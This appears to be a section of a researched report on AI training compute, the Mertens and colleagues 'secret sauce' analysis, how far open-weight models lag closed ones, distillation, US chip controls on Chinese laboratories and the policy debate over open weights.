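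Far fewer groups work at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's Astra probably took more. The models with the best test results come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, ahead of Astra's 169, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166 a month earlier. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14).

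### Costs and clusters

Companies rarely publish what a large run cost, but a rough estimate is possible for Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose xAI used GPUs with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the rating of the chips in Alps, and reached 40% utilisation:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million GPU-hours

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $700 million. Other reasonable assumptions would change this estimate by several hundred million dollars. At the same price, Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours would cost about $12 million. A national research programme can therefore afford to train a competent large model, but a frontier run costs as much as a major scientific facility. Neither estimate includes the cost of experiments.

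Ben Cottier, whose 2022 interviews had pointed to computing power as the main barrier, has since helped to measure who owns it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate its electrical power from the rooftop cooling equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably held. They estimated that its computing power was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

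SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has the computing power of over 1.1 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Alps, one of the largest machines open to academic users, has fewer than 11,000 GPUs of roughly H100 speed, or about a hundredth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. But developers can rent computing power abroad, as several Chinese companies do, so a chip's location doesn't show who uses it.

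### Computing power and "secret sauce"

Frontier developers have more computing power than others, but that alone doesn't prove it is why their models are better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate computing power from technique, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

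ln(yᵢ ÷ (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score of model i, corrected for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly, which can keep rising although the score can't pass 100%. The constant β₀ sets the starting level. The other terms stand for possible sources of a good score:

- cᵢ is the training computation, from the rule of six, and β is the gain from ten times as much.
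- δₜ is the advantage shared by all models released in the same period. The study divides its two and a half years into three periods.
- νⱼ is the advantage of company j. Ten major developers each have their own value, and the rest share values by size.
- εᵢ is whatever remains, and is specific to the model.

Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scored 30% would then score about 49%. Models from the last period had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first. Dividing by β converts this into an equivalent amount of computing:

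10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period. This part of the progress reached the whole field through papers, code, better data or staff who changed employers.

Across all 809 models, differences in computing power explain 32% of the variation in performance, and differences between companies explain 14%. Nearly half is not explained by computing power, company or period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The table gives their breakdown of two changes, in log-odds.

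| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best model's training computation grew about 5,000-fold, enough alone to account for more than the whole improvement. In the last column, the score hardly changed while the computation needed fell 50-fold. Know-how thus seems to have done more to reduce the computation that modest models need than to improve the best models.

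### Problems with the computing estimates

The frontier result depends on outsiders' guesses. Mertens and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP, based on a website's estimates of its size and training data. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run before Astra. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, compute would still account for most of the improvement, 2.2 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9.

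Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's estimates and again found that computing dominated. But this check has a more serious problem with its figure for its best model, DeepSeek-V3. They put the model at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about an eighteenth of its parameters for each token, so they evidently applied the rule of six to all its parameters instead of the active ones.

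By Epoch AI's figure, training compute rose only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. At 0.79 points per tenfold increase, that accounts for about 0.5 of a 1.8-point improvement. Correcting the data would also change the regression's other estimates, so 0.5 is only a rough estimate. Even so, it looks much less certain that compute is the dominant factor for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open-weight models.

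### What the company effect contains

Mertens and colleagues find large differences in what they call a company's "secret sauce", its advantage over others using the same amount of computing. Microsoft's models performed as if they had used 60 times as much computing as small developers' models, and Nvidia's about 61 times as much. DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3, probably because the computing used for its mixture-of-experts models was overestimated.

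The company effect covers anything that makes a company's models consistently better than the computing used to train them would predict. Mertens and colleagues name fine-tuning methods, high-quality data, "teacher models" and engineering. The two highest-ranked companies relied heavily on teacher models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a bigger model and training the result to imitate the original. The computing used to train the original does not count towards Minitron's total. A factor of 60 can therefore reflect access to a good teacher model as much as skill in training.

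The engineering described in earlier sections hardly affects this measure. The rule of six counts only the arithmetic a model needs, so teams at 30% and 50% utilisation get the same c for the same model. Engineers who keep 16,000 GPUs running make a larger c possible, and the regression counts the result as an effect of computing power. "Scale" therefore includes both the chips and the skill to use them, so the 80 to 90% figure doesn't show that chips alone matter.

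For the leading closed laboratories, the estimated company effect is also too imprecise to be useful. The estimate for OpenAI is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and the figures for Anthropic and xAI are similar. None of the three is statistically distinguishable from the small developers, although these laboratories' methods are the most closely guarded in the field.

Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for the amount of compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialised models and experiments, but it also suggests that a company that has trained one efficient model can't be sure of repeating the result.

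About 770 of the 809 models are based on only 211 base models, and a version that someone else fine-tuned is assigned the original's computing total. The sample is useful for studying how computing relates to scores, but its size greatly overstates how many groups have pre-trained a model.

The dataset also ends in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming common. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because the data did not include the computing used while answering. When they included these models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale. Later models also suggest a weaker link between scale and performance. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's total, yet it scored slightly higher a month later. An eightfold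 advantage in computing evidently did not guarantee a lead, although both totals are speculative and the scores' margins of error overlap.

### How far open-weight models lag

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a more direct measure of catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. In the second study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the leading model. A match meant that the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the test results. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months.

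Other researchers have measured narrower skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) is the newest general comparison.

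| Study | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
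| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The estimates in the table come from different tests and methods, and four months is well inside the interval for October 2025, so they don't show that the lag has grown steadily. AISI, which compared its own results over time, found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

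### Why a short lag is weak evidence of shared know-how

The lag between open and closed models depends on what companies decide to release. It briefly disappeared in mid-2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model, more than the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's. The gap closed because a company with a frontier-scale cluster released its model's weights, which didn't require anyone else to learn how to train such a model. In April 2026, Meta released its Muse Spark model without the weights. Such a decision can lengthen the lag immediately, without any loss of training know-how.

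Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier's computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, copying other laboratories' methods or distilling their models. It finds that only distillation clearly helps these developers more than it helps rivals with more computing power, who can also invent and copy.

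Distillation can be remarkably cheap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, can pass on much of its ability through about 4 billion tokens of output. For a student model with 32 billion parameters, one pass over that text takes

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Distilling the student would take about 540 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, or under three days on one eight-GPU server. Somebody still has to pre-train the student, but it can be another company's open-weight model, as it was here with Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A group could therefore release an impressive model without having dealt with cluster failures.

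How much of the teacher's ability survives depends on the student's size and on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student nearly matches its teacher on mathematics but is far behind on science questions. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed across a broad range of skills severalfold, but not tenfold. Developers also usually need to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model, so distillation doesn't replace all training skill.

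Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, which, if true, would explain some of the catching up. Laboratories only three or four months behind a closed model must usually have started before its release or taken a shortcut, because a laboratory that learned the model's methods on release day might still need three months to train its own.

Unreleased models bias the figures in the other direction. Closed laboratories sometimes keep their best systems private, so comparing public models can understate their lead. Benchmarks can also understate it. Epoch AI warns that makers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for well-known tests, and such models tend to do worse on private tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that a single set of benchmarks can't fairly compare models released years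 apart, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

Chinese laboratories offer a partial natural test of what skill can achieve with limited hardware. US export controls restrict their access to the best chips, but they can read the same papers and use the same open code as everyone else. China's domestic chip supply is also small. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese laboratories also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

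Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, shared progress would explain less than a factor of two over so short a time. Unless the speculative estimate for GPT-5 is far too high, the remaining factor of about six must have come from Moonshot's own skill, distillation or choices that suited the tests.

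The test is only partial because the controls never completely cut these companies off from advanced chips. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas suppliers. Other Chinese developers have also used foreign data centres, and some advanced chips have been smuggled into China.

In November 2026, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since the 19th requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if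 it loses all overseas computing. Moonshot would still have the same engineers and code, so this is fairly direct evidence that access to chips now limits its pace more than know-how does, although it is a forecast and comes from unnamed sources.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

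If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the chip rule caused. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also attributes the slower rollouts to stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation (learning from their models). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes the two pressures as arriving together.

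### Two readings for policy

People who worry about misuse or about losing a technological lead conclude that chips are the main thing governments can still control, since anyone can copy a training framework but a hundred thousand GPUs are hard to make or hide. Mertens and colleagues say that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant at the frontier without superior access to computing. They also warn that efficiency gains make existing capabilities cheaper for malicious users. By their figures, chip controls can delay a rival's next frontier model but do much less to keep older capabilities scarce, because the computing needed to reach a given score keeps falling.

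Open weights spread capabilities faster still, because users don't have to train anything. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare and that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards.

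Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). He argued that a criminal group can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. American AI companies also want the government to act against distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

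Supporters of openness reply that outsiders need access to a system to check it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in 2024 partly on the grounds that wide scrutiny makes them safer. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and AISI and CAISI could download that model and test it without its maker's permission. On this view, know-how matters because it lets universities and public bodies train models themselves instead of relying on a company's account of how training works.

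The arguments about misuse mostly concern weights, while this last argument concerns data, code and training records. A government could therefore restrict the weights of a dangerous model and still encourage people to publish run diaries and training frameworks. Many companies already do the reverse, releasing weights but little about how they trained them. A university can study how such a model behaves, but to find out how that behaviour arose in training, it needs a fully open model like Apertus or a training run of its own. Both are currently far smaller than the largest closed runs, so public researchers can't study what appears only at frontier scale.
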